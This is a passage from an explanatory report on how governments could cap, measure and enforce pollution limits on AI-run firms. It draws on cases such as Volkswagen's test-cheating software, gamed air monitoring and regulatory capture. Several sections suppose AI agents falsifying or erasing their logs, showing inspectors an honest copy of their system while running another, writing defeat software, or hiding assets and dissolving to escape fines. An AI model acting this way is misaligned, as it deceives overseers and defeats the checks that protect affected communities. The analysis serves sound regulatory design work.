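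This design rewards efficient plants and spares growing industries, which suits a country that is still industrialising, but it does not limit total pollution. In August 2025 the government announced that it would introduce absolute caps from 2027, starting with industries whose emissions were fairly stable, where a cap is easiest to introduce. AI-run firms would more likely be in the fastest-growing industries.

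The same weakness appears in a recent plan for AI companies. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want to limit the electricity that large AI companies use to run their finished models for customers. Their aims are to reduce emissions and to help small companies, which could sell spare permits if they were efficient. Each company would receive free permits according to

permits = computing done × standard power per unit of computing × adjustment

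The adjustment could favour companies that use clean energy. Companies could save or trade permits, and a governing body would punish any company that exceeded its allowance.

Bornstein and Bedi give a proof that companies would compute less under the plan. In a simple version of their model, a company that does *x* units of computing loses 1/*x* through weaker performance and pays *a* for each unit. It does best with *x* = 1/√*a*, which is 10 units if *a* is 0.01. If permits cost *b* per unit, the best amount is

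*x* = 1 / √(*a* + *b*)

and with *b* at 0.03 the company cuts its computing to five units.

The proof assumes a fixed allowance, but in Bornstein and Bedi's formula the allowance grows with the company's computing. A company that exactly meets the standard earns the one permit it needs for each extra unit, so the permit price cancels out and it goes back to 10 units. If a company uses 20% less power per unit than the standard, each unit earns it enough permits for 1.25 units, and it can sell the spare quarter. Its cost per unit falls to 0.01 − 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0025, and it does best with 20 units, twice as many as with no scheme. Basing permits on the average of the past two years, as the EU does for its free permits, would delay this effect without removing it. The EU also has a fixed overall cap, which Bornstein and Bedi's plan lacks.

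Even with a fixed total, the plan would limit only a small part of what threatens habitability. It leaves out the electricity used to train new models, because Bornstein and Bedi fear a limit would damage research. Like a tax on tokens, it would also miss coal burned by an AI-run steelworks. By their estimate, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts in 2025 released about 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day, roughly one nine-thousandth of the emissions in the EU market. Data centres as a whole use far more electricity, and the International Energy Agency expects them to use nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an average of 0.11 terawatts, or about half a percent of the energy people use.

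### Which conditions AI-run firms would meet

In the programmes that worked, regulators knew where the pollution came from, could measure it, and asked for cuts that firms could afford. The firms had money and known addresses, and the government could have closed them.

| Condition | Evidence from past programmes | High leverage | Reduced leverage | Low leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, known sources | About 3,200 units in the sulphur market; anonymous traders in the EU fraud | Yes | Mostly; large plants are hard to hide, but new ones appear quickly | Partly; satellites still show large plants, but nobody has to register |
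| Measurable emissions | Continuous monitors for sulphur; poor early records in Europe | Yes for chimneys, less so for toxic waste | Partly; firms may control the instruments | Only from a distance |
| Affordable cuts | Cheap low-sulphur coal; no time to build in Los Angeles | Yes, if growth is moderate | Yes, if growth is moderate | Yes, but firms have little reason to make them |
| Solvent firms that officials can find | Power companies could pay $2,000 a ton; fraudulent traders vanished | Yes | Mostly for firms with plants, less for firms that exist only as software | Firms are rich, but nobody can collect |
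| A government that could close a firm | American and European regulators could | Yes | In law, but it may not be able to afford it | No |

With high leverage, AI-run firms would meet all five conditions about as well as power companies did, provided that regulators kept up with growth. Regulators can issue permits to plants rather than companies, so the number of firms matters less. A million AI-run companies might own only a few thousand large furnaces, power stations and chemical works between them. Small sources that are easy to move, such as robots with engines, would be much harder to cover, and a tax on their fuel would probably work better.

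When the government has less leverage over firms, the last condition is the least likely to hold. Suppose a group of plants runs out of permits in October. Under the sulphur programme's rules, the owners would pay the fine and lose permits the next year. If they refused, the government would have to close plants that supply a third of its revenue, and the owners know this. It could instead issue extra permits, as the Los Angeles regulator in effect did when it let power stations pay a fee. One such exception in a crisis may be sensible, but if firms come to expect it every year, the cap no longer limits them.

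Even if people had little leverage, a permit market could continue among the firms, provided they had their own reasons to limit a pollutant, such as dust that damages chip factories. The firms would set the cap to suit their machines. People might get cleaner air as a side effect, but they would have no say in the cap.

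## Measuring emissions and making firms pay

A pollution tax, a permit system and a contract between a firm and its neighbours all depend on someone who can inspect the firm, fine it, seize its property if it refuses to pay, and close it if it keeps breaking the rules. A government without these powers can announce a tax or a cap, but firms can choose whether to obey.

Voluntary agreements among rival firms cannot replace a government. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry in which firms replace workers with AI and lose some of the money those workers used to spend. With ten firms, each keeps everything it saves by automating a job but bears only a tenth of the lost sales. Each firm does best by automating too much, whatever its rivals do, so a voluntary agreement to hold back falls apart. The model does not cover pollution, but a firm that pollutes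 shared air has the same incentive. Of the six policies Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only a Pigouvian tax fully corrects the problem, and they assume a government that can collect it.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, treats law-breaking as a choice like any other. People break the law when they expect to do better that way than by obeying it. A firm that cares only about its average profit will therefore obey when

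chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

In the heat example, when cuts cost 20% more than the regulator expected, permits sold for $660 billion a year per terawatt, or $660 million per gigawatt. A gigawatt is about a third of the heat from a large nuclear reactor. A firm that releases an extra gigawatt for a year without a permit saves $660 million. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the penalty must exceed $660 million / 0.1, or $6.6 billion, to deter cheating.

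Inspectors and courts cost money, but a fine costs society almost nothing because the government gains what the firm loses. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those few. Real offenders seem to respond more to a higher chance of detection than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment. An AI-run firm that maximised its average profit would respond equally to both, so a government might be tempted to police such firms with huge fines and very few inspectors.

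This stops working when the fine exceeds what the government can take. If it can seize only $3 billion, a fine of $6.6 billion deters no better than one of $3 billion, and the chance of detection has to reach 660 / 3,000, or 22%. If uncontrolled heat then doubled and the permit price rose to $1,860 million per gigawatt, the chance would have to reach 62%, unless the government could also seize more. In the American sulphur market, the $2,000 fine had risen with inflation to about $3,000 a ton by 2005. A company that fell one ton short that year also risked losing a permit worth $1,200, so a 29% chance of detection was enough to make cheating unprofitable. The monitors on every unit brought the actual chance much closer to 100%.

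### When a firm cannot pay

Lawyers call people "judgment proof" when they cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Such people take too many risks and too few precautions.

Suppose an accident at a firm's plant would do $1 billion of damage, and a safety system costing $5 million a year would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. The system is worth buying because it prevents an average of $10 million of damage a year. But a firm that owns $200 million can't lose more than that, so the system saves it an average of only $2 million a year, and it doesn't buy it. The firm would need to own $500 million for the system to pay for itself.

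Courts can halve that figure with a negligence rule, which holds the firm liable only if it went without the system. The firm then compares $5 million with 2% of its wealth, so $250 million is enough. But the court has to know which precautions are reasonable. A careful firm also pays nothing for the accidents it still causes, so too many firms may open dangerous plants.

Some firms could pay for the harm they cause but never get caught. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call these "disappearing defendants". They separate them from judgment-proof firms, which can't pay what they owe, because economists had often treated the two as the same. An AI-run firm could be both if it moved its money and then dissolved itself. Requiring firms to hold more money would not help catch the ones that disappear.

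The most direct remedy for firms that cannot pay is a deposit. In the heat example, a firm could hand over a little more than $3.6 billion that the government could not otherwise reach. It would then have more than $6.6 billion to lose, and a 10% chance of detection would again be enough. A weaker version requires a firm to own some minimum amount before it may operate. Shavell objects that this shuts out some worthwhile businesses. A chemical plant might be capable of millions of dollars of damage but cause only $100,000 on average, and a $2 million minimum would exclude a firm willing to pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that the best minimum is therefore lower than the full harm. His calculation measures both gains and harm in money, so people who would refuse any sum for their only water supply would want a higher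 minimum. Firms can also hide assets from courts, which is a reason for the government to hold the money itself.

Deposits are expensive when firms can earn high returns on their money. If the firm could earn 30% a year on its $3.6 billion, leaving it idle with the government would cost about $1.1 billion a year. That is more than the price of the $660 million permit the deposit is meant to ensure the firm buys. The government could reduce this cost by investing the deposit for the firm.

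Compulsory insurance needs less money up front. In Shavell's example, a person owns $100,000 and has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage. Without insurance, that person expects to pay $1,000. With compulsory cover of $500,000, the premium is $5,000, which discourages risks that are not worthwhile. Few would buy the cover voluntarily, because most of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. If insurers can see what precautions a firm takes, they can charge careful firms less and so do some of the inspecting. If they cannot, an insured firm may take less care than an uninsured one. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because it feared this.

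Insurance suits accidents better than deliberate cheating, since American courts may refuse to enforce coverage for conduct contrary to public policy. AI-run firms would also be hard to insure because, as Hadfield and Koh note, copies of the same AI agent tend to make the same mistakes. A thousand plants using one system could have accidents in the same week and bankrupt the insurer.

A third remedy is to make the firm's owners pay. Shavell expects this to reduce risk to the extent that the owners have money and can control the firm. A human-run parent company like Andon Labs, which employs the staff of its AI-run shop, meets both conditions. If the owner is another AI-run firm whose money can't be collected, owner liability does little to reduce risk.

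Better detection reduces the need for all three remedies. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, a penalty of just over $1.32 billion would deter the firm in the heat example, and the firm would need no deposit.

### How firms beat the measurements

Volkswagen's engineers could not design a diesel engine that met American limits on nitrogen oxides and would still attract enough buyers, so they wrote software to cheat the test. The software, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), ran the pollution controls properly when it detected the exact driving pattern that regulators had published for their laboratory tests. On the road it cut the controls back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. In 2014 the engineers improved the software by having it also check the angle of the steering wheel.

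Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, starting with the 2009 model year. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in March 2014 by testing cars on the road, and Volkswagen employees then misled regulators for another 18 months. The settlement required the company to test its cars on the road with the same kind of portable equipment the researchers had used. An AI-run firm with thousands of furnaces could write software like this for each one, so inspectors would need to test the furnaces in ordinary use and without warning.

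A predictable monitoring schedule is enough to encourage cheating, even without special software. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure fine particles in the air only once every six days, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 and found that particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and it almost vanished when the county's air had been good. There was no gap at sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared where the EPA retired a monitor.

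Cities were also 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, on monitored days. Local governments face penalties when their air breaks the limit, so some may have helped to game the test. The 1.6% pollution gap is small, but it came from ordinary firms and cities with limited ability to coordinate. Daily measurement would have prevented it, and would have cost about $41,000 per site each year instead of $21,000, or about $12 million more a year across the roughly 600 sites.

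The best evidence on inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. Under the ordinary system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost up to 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some readings. In 29% of cases they falsely reported a reading as within the limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The state already threatened to ban dishonest auditors and limited how long one firm could audit the same plant, but neither rule had stopped the false reporting.

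For about half of the plants, Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. It is unclear which of the changes mattered most, because they were made together.

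The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest plants cut the most. They had good reason to, because Gujarat's regulator can close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and it saves the harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest auditing would probably have achieved much less without the threat of these penalties.

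These methods should also work for AI-run firms, and some could be cheaper, since sensors and software can take readings constantly. They would be weakest in a market where AI-run firms also supplied the auditors and sensors. Paying an auditor from a central fund would not make it independent if the same company owned both the auditor and the plant.

### What a penalty means to an AI-run firm

Volkswagen's $4.3 billion in penalties came to about $7,300 per car. Krisher and White, of the Associated Press, report a total cost of about $21 billion, including repairs and buybacks. The Department of Justice also charged six executives and employees, and its deputy head stressed that the conspiracy involved "flesh-and-blood individuals". Shavell notes that the fear of prison can deter people when the threat of losing money would not.

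If an AI system designed the cheating software, prosecutors might have nobody to jail, because no person may have intended it or even known about it. Deleting the system is the closest equivalent to prison, but the threat would deter only a system whose goals gave it a reason to keep running, and the firm could replace it with a copy. Fines still deter a firm that needs money to buy materials and electricity, though how strongly depends on how much the government can collect.

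A firm that can copy itself can easily avoid fines by selling its plants cheaply to a new company run by a copy of the same AI system and leaving the old company with the debt. Governments can block this by attaching the debt to the plants, so that whoever buys them owes the money. Maritime law already does this for some debts, which stay with a ship after its owner sells it.

Money is also easier to move than a furnace. A court can order a bank to freeze an account, but if a firm holds digital currency directly, officials need the firm's secret key or the help of whoever issues the currency. In Critch's story, the firms issue their own. The government could then count on seizing only physical assets such as plants and land, but that is still a useful threat. A firm that loses a plant also loses the profit it would have earned there, so losing a plant that would sell for $3 billion could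 cost it far more than that. The loss is smaller if robots can build a replacement abroad in six months.

### Who is legally responsible

In most countries an AI system cannot own property or be sued, but a company can, whether people or software make its decisions. A court can therefore fine an AI-run steelworks like any other. The company's owners usually aren't liable for its debts, which is why it matters so much if the company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay what it owes.

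Legal scholars disagree about whether a company could have no people in it. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that someone could set up a limited liability company, write a founding agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and leave. Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies would do best in crime, because they cannot be punished as people can. LoPucki also argued that governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, and that companies can move their registration to more lenient places.

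Critics replied that company law assumes human members. Under a widely used American model law, a company closes after 90 days without members, though Bayern thinks a founding agreement can override that rule. Utah and Idaho have since passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws may change little in practice, because one person can own a company on paper and approve whatever the software recommends. LoPucki's point about registration is harder to answer, because a regulator who cannot tell who controls a company does not know whom to hold liable.

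Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make AI agents accountable, both of which start by identifying the agents. Governments have long needed to identify people to collect money from them. The Chinese state of Qin imposed surnames on its people in the fourth century BC, partly to tax them, but no comparable register of AI agents exists.

One option is to register each agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. But courts seldom hold people liable for acts they could not foresee or control, and people now give agents very general instructions, such as "make a million dollars". Lawmakers would have to drop this limit on liability for AI agents, which would give owners a strong reason to restrict what their agents may do.

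The other option is to let agents be sued in their own name, which *How to Count AIs* also favours, and to require them to hold property that a court can seize. This works like a deposit and has the same weakness when the property is worth less than the gain from cheating. For plants that could make a region uninhabitable, a government should probably require both a liable owner and a deposit.

### Whether software is easier to inspect than people

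There is a good case that AI-run firms would be easier to police than firms run by people. Volkswagen's employees kept deleting files even after the company admitted the fraud, and no investigator could replay their thoughts. Software can record every instruction it receives and every decision it makes. An inspector could also copy a firm's AI system and test it in a thousand simulated situations where it could skip a permit, which nobody can do with a human manager.

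The case depends on who keeps the records. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents might erase or falsify their own histories, and a firm could give inspectors an honest copy of its AI system while running a different one. Firms would have to send each record to storage they could not alter as soon as they made it. Even a complete log might show what a system did but not why, because neural networks are hard to interpret.

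Emissions rules are less vulnerable to this than most, because an inspector needs to know only how much a furnace released, not why. Hadfield and Koh contrast AI with cars, which regulators can judge by testing the finished product, but Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests and then polluted far more on the road. Regulators can learn more by measuring a plant's emissions in normal operation than by examining its software or its laboratory results.

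Satellites can help measure emissions, though they miss some pollution. The one Zou used passed over at about 10:30 each morning and averaged the air over squares ten kilometres wide, so it could have missed pollution released at night or failed to separate one firm's pollution from its neighbours'. Newer satellites that stay above one region measure some gases every hour of daylight. Inspectors on the ground still have to identify the plant responsible and collect evidence that would stand up in court.

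### Which powers last

| Power | With reduced leverage | With low leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Measure from a distance | Yes | Yes, if people still run the satellites |
| Enter plants and read records | Yes in law, though firms may delay or mislead | Only if firms allow it |
| Fine | Up to what the government can seize or already holds | Only from deposits that people still control |
| Seize property | Plants and land, but few digital assets | No |
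| Close a plant | One or two at a time | No |

If firms have less leverage, a minister who could not close a whole group of plants without missing pension payments might still close one of them. Competition helps because rivals take over the closed plant's business, so the country loses little output. The rivals would need permits for any extra pollution.

This works only while most firms obey. If they all stop buying permits at once, the minister again has to choose between the river and the pensions. She therefore needs to punish the first firm that refuses, before others learn that refusing is safe.

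If people had little leverage over firms, they could know exactly how much poison a plant released, and who released it, without being able to do anything about it. Deposits would help only if firms could not cancel them. A deposit in a currency the firms issued would be worthless as soon as they decided not to honour it.

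## Keeping the regulator independent of the firms it regulates

A regulator can have the power to inspect, fine and close a firm and still choose not to use it. Economists call this regulatory capture when the regulator has drifted toward serving the firms it regulates, which can happen without bribes.

### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

In 1971 the United States limited oil imports, officially for national defence. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), estimated that this cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 for each American. The oil industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Stigler thought a direct vote would have ended the quotas, but people elect representatives who decide thousands of questions, and few voters will study a policy that costs them $25 a year. An oil company with millions at stake will study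 it closely and can reward helpful politicians with donations.

Stigler concluded that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, but his evidence was thin. He found, for example, that in the early 1930s American states with short railway hauls, where trucks competed most with trains, set stricter limits on truck weights. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that such states may have had more people living near the roads, which is a good reason to keep heavy trucks off them. People with small, scattered losses also sometimes win, as when American environmental laws passed in the 1970s against industry opposition.

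AI could help residents win more disputes over pollution rules. A resident's AI agent could read every proposed rule for a few cents and explain what it would do to the local river. The resident would still have little reason to campaign, since one person rarely changes the result. AI-run firms are also tempted to leave lobbying to others, but a few firms with a lot at stake can organise more easily than a million residents.

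### Balancing firms against voters

The economist Sam Peltzman refined Stigler's theory in 1976. In his model, politicians want support from both firms and consumers, so neither side gets everything. The river where the best amount of waste was 60 tonnes shows how this works. Suppose an official counts each dollar that firms spend on cleanup as heavily as two dollars of damage to residents. The official would then allow *x* tonnes, where

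2*x* = 2 × 3(100 − *x*)

This gives 75 tonnes, or about 94 if the official counted firms' dollars ten times as heavily. The figure stays below 100 at any weight, because the last few tonnes cost firms almost nothing to cut.

At 75 tonnes the rule still provides 86% of the benefit of the best rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this weak capture, because the public is still better off than with no rule. They reserve strong capture for cases where it would be better to abolish or replace the rule. The distinction is useful but can mislead near a threshold. If the river becomes undrinkable above 70 tonnes, the town loses its drinking water at 75 tonnes, even though the capture is weak.

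The weights can also change. Firms that supply most of a government's revenue will count for more with politicians, and residents who no longer work or pay much tax may count for less. The limit could then rise year after year, even if officials behave as they did before.

### Knowing less than the firm

Suppose lawmakers want a plant to cut its waste if doing so costs less than $5 million. The true cost is $2 million, but only the plant and the agency's engineers know that. If the engineers keep quiet, the plant avoids the cut and saves $2 million, so it could offer them favours worth up to that amount.

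Laffont and Tirole argue in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) that the government should reduce what a firm stands to gain from influencing its regulator. Lawmakers could order the same pollution cut at every plant regardless of cost. The firm would then gain nothing from the silence of the regulator's engineers, but money would be wasted at plants where cuts are expensive. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm also keeps less of any money it saves, so it gains less by hiding savings and has less reason to make them. An industry's influence depends on more than how much it can spend, and is greater when lawmakers know much less than the industry does.

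An AI-run firm might have thousands of AI engineers studying its furnaces while the agency regulating it has ten people. The agency might then ask the firm to model its own emissions, or use an AI system built by the firm's supplier. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* summarises work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, which shows that even honest regulators can end up favouring an industry when they depend on it for specialist information.

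A regulator relies less on firms for information when it sets a cap based on a physical threshold than when it sets a tax. To set the right tax, it has to know what cleanup costs, and the firms know that best. But it can cap arsenic in a town's water by asking doctors how much makes the water unsafe.

### Jobs after office

Firms can reward friendly officials by hiring them later. De Chiara and Schwarz, in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why a firm may prefer this to a bribe. Bribes are secret, but everyone can see which former officials get good jobs, so current officials can work out what the firm rewards. No one has to make an agreement that would break anti-corruption rules.

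But the prospect of a private-sector job can make officials tougher. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the American financial regulator who later joined law firms defending its targets had generally been more aggressive in enforcement, probably to show off their skill. In the Washington office, such lawyers had been less aggressive. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, notes that worries about this "revolving door" have rested largely on anecdotes, though researchers are now measuring it.

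An AI-run firm could pay former officials as advisers even if it needed few employees, and a well-paid position would tempt officials more if most other jobs had disappeared. If the regulator's staff were AI systems, the prospect of a job would not tempt them, but one company might supply AI to both the regulator and the firms, and earn far more from the firms. That company would have the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the plant it audits.

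### How often capture happens

In a 2006 review, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó called evidence on the causes and effects of regulatory capture "scarce". Igan and Lambert (2019), in *Bank Lobbying*, concluded that later findings on banks are consistent with capture. Moss and Carpenter think the evidence is improving but still see little sign that capture is usually strong or pervasive.

Carpenter and Moss think people allege regulatory capture far more often than they prove it. Every rule helps somebody, so it is easy to assume that whoever benefits from a rule shaped it. They want an accuser to show what the public interest was, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry intended and helped cause the shift. They admit that this standard may miss some real cases, which seems likely, since firms seldom write down their intentions. When a regulator protects a region's last clean water,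 it would be better to investigate too many suspicions of capture than too few.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows how hard it can be to tell whether an industry has captured its regulator. In April 2010 an explosion on a drilling rig working for BP killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service, the US agency responsible for offshore drilling, had exempted the well from a detailed environmental review. A *Wall Street Journal* columnist called the agency a "rubber stamp for BP". Government investigators reported that inspectors at its office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating a job there.

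The Lake Charles office, which appears to have been captured, did not oversee BP's well. Christopher Carrigan's study of the agency, in Carpenter and Moss's book, found that industry did influence it, but much of the pressure to favour drilling came from voters and elected politicians. They had told the same agency to bring in oil revenue and to police the companies that paid it. The government later broke up the agency and gave revenue collection to a separate office.

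A government that depended on taxes from AI-run firms would have the same conflict on a larger scale. Separating the tax office from the pollution inspectors would help only a little, because the ministers in charge of both would still need the money.

### Firms that argue better than people

Regulators can also come to see the world as the industry does, even if they want nothing from it. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. It could become more common if firms' AI systems are more persuasive than the people on the other side.

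Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 15 minutes. A control group discussed a non-political topic.

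| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching on the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

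The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied almost immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners were making things up.

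The participants were members of the public, and officials who know their subject would probably be harder to persuade. AI's lead was smaller among better-informed participants (5.4 points) than among less-informed ones (7.0 points). Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a firm negotiating a permit may talk to the same officials every week, so its influence would have less time to fade.

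The results suggest that a regulator could take an easy precaution by limiting the length of firms' submissions, as courts limit lawyers' briefs, and requiring a source for every factual claim. It could also give residents' representatives as much space as the firms and an equally good AI system, though the experiments did not test what happens when both sides use AI to argue.

### States that no longer need their citizens

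All these mechanisms depend on the government having some reason to care about its citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could remove that reason. States have invested in schools and granted political rights partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and fill government offices. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and even dictators have to worry about revolt. If AI systems provide the revenue, the administration and the security forces, a government loses little by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue but have less effect on what the government does.

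Kulveit and colleagues also make the comparison with oil states, and add that rulers can use oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

The comparison has important exceptions. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and remains one. Botswana has held regular elections while depending heavily on diamonds. Researchers also disagree about the general pattern. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil tends to hinder democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil or minerals did not make them less democratic.

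Norway's example is only partly reassuring, because its government still needs people to work and pay taxes. The Gulf monarchies may be a closer match for an economy of AI-run firms. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work there, and citizens pay little tax but receive generous benefits. The rulers still depend on citizens' loyalty, though AI security forces would weaken that dependence. Even comfortable citizens are also poorly placed to object to a polluting plant if they have little political power.

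Unlike AI-run firms, human rulers need somewhere to live, which gives them a reason to keep their country habitable. That reason is weaker for rich rulers, who can buy filtered air and move away from a dirty river.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how governments might give up control before that point. Because they need growth and fear rival countries, they exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies absorb energy, logistics and other industries until they can threaten a country with something like a national strike by cutting off its access to their systems. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic, though the incentive to grant exemptions already exists.

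### A dispute over gas turbines in Memphis

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in south-west Memphis, Tennessee, near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had poor air. The local grid could not quickly supply enough electricity, so xAI brought in gas turbines without air-pollution permits. The county health department said it had no authority over portable turbines that stayed for less than a year.

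The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit, photographed the site from the air in spring 2025. It counted 35 turbines, and a thermal camera showed 33 giving off heat, although the mayor had said that only 15 were in use. The group estimated that the turbines could release 1,200 to 2,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. The city commissioned air tests, which found no dangerous levels of pollution but did not measure ozone, the main component of smog.

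On 17 June the law centre, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, gave notice that it would sue xAI under the Clean Air Act. On 2 July the county granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines, and the opponents appealed. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency said that being portable does not exempt turbines like these from needing a permit. By then xAI was also running turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the state let them operate temporarily without permits.

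City leaders wanted the investment and tax revenue, and the council voted to spend a quarter of xAI's city property taxes on nearby neighbourhoods. That could explain the county's lenient reading of the law without any improper pressure from xAI, so the public record doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture, though the effect on people breathing the exhaust was much the same.

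AI companies also spend heavily on politics. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million of federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta about $26 million. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that backs candidates who favour light AI regulation, raised $125 million in 2025, including large sums from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who want stricter AI rules. Most of this money is aimed at AI regulation rather than pollution, but politicians elected with its help may also hesitate to close power plants owned by the donors.

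### Testing the safeguards

Fixed formulas leave officials with fewer favors to give firms. A law might cut the number of permits for a river by 5% after any year in which a monitor reads above a set level. Firms could not then persuade an official to make an exception, so they would lobby the legislature to change the formula, as European industry has done with the rules for absorbing surplus carbon permits. That is still an improvement, because a change in the law is public and an official's leniency often isn't. The formula also has to use readings that firms cannot control.

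Citizens can use lawsuits to enforce pollution law when an agency does nothing. The Clean Air Act lets anyone sue a polluter after 60 days' notice. In Memphis, the county granted a permit about two weeks after the notice, but the permit legalised 15 of the turbines. A captured agency can block a citizen's lawsuit by bringing its own case against the firm, if a court accepts that the agency is pursuing it diligently. Courts are also slow, and a judgment does little good if a river has already passed a threshold. AI could make lawsuits much cheaper for residents to prepare, though firms could also use it to overwhelm them with replies.

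Splitting power between rival agencies makes collusion harder, because a firm has to win over all of them. Moss and Carpenter doubt that this helps when the agencies' problem is a lack of expertise, since the split leaves each with even fewer experts. The agencies would also have to use different AI suppliers. Schön and colleagues warn that a few models already dominate the field, and two agencies that consulted the same model could make the same mistake.

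Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, found that American states that elect their regulators were more pro-consumer, because voters could judge the regulator separately from the government's other work. But electricity consumers may want low prices more than clean air, so an elected regulator won't necessarily do more to protect the environment.

Publishing raw data reduces the advantage that firms get from knowing more than their regulator. University researchers, not regulators, exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and images taken from a small plane contradicted the official account in Memphis. Publishing every reading, including the failed ones, lets outsiders notice what a summary leaves out and gives journalists something to report. Moss and Carpenter describe research showing that American mine-safety inspectors become more aggressive after well-publicised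 disasters. But publishing data does not force a government to act, and firms' AI systems could produce many plausible explanations for every bad reading.

A regulator could use its own AI tools to check the firms' explanations. Before an official read an explanation, the tools could trace each claim to its source, rerun the firm's calculations and compare its figures with satellite readings. Checking a claim is often easier than inventing one, so the regulator might need much less computing power than the firms. It would need to run the tools on machines it controlled and test them with planted false claims, because a tool that missed errors in the firms' favour would be worse than none.

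These safeguards suit governments that still have some leverage over firms. If that leverage shrank, formulas and public data would probably last longest because they depend least on any one official's courage, whereas lawsuits depend on the government enforcing court orders. If people had little leverage, firms would have no need to capture the regulator because they could ignore it.

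## Bringing every country and producer under the rules

Even an honest regulator with strong powers has authority in only one country. Carbon dioxide from one country spreads through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, and a firm that dislikes one country's rules can build its next plant in another. Protecting the climate therefore depends on many governments that cannot give one another orders.

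### Why separate producers do too little

A habitable Earth, like clean air in the sooty town, is a public good for everyone who needs one. In *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), the American economist Paul Samuelson showed that one more unit of such a good is worth providing if it costs less than the combined gains of everyone who benefits. He also saw that each person does better by pretending to value the good less than they do and letting others pay.

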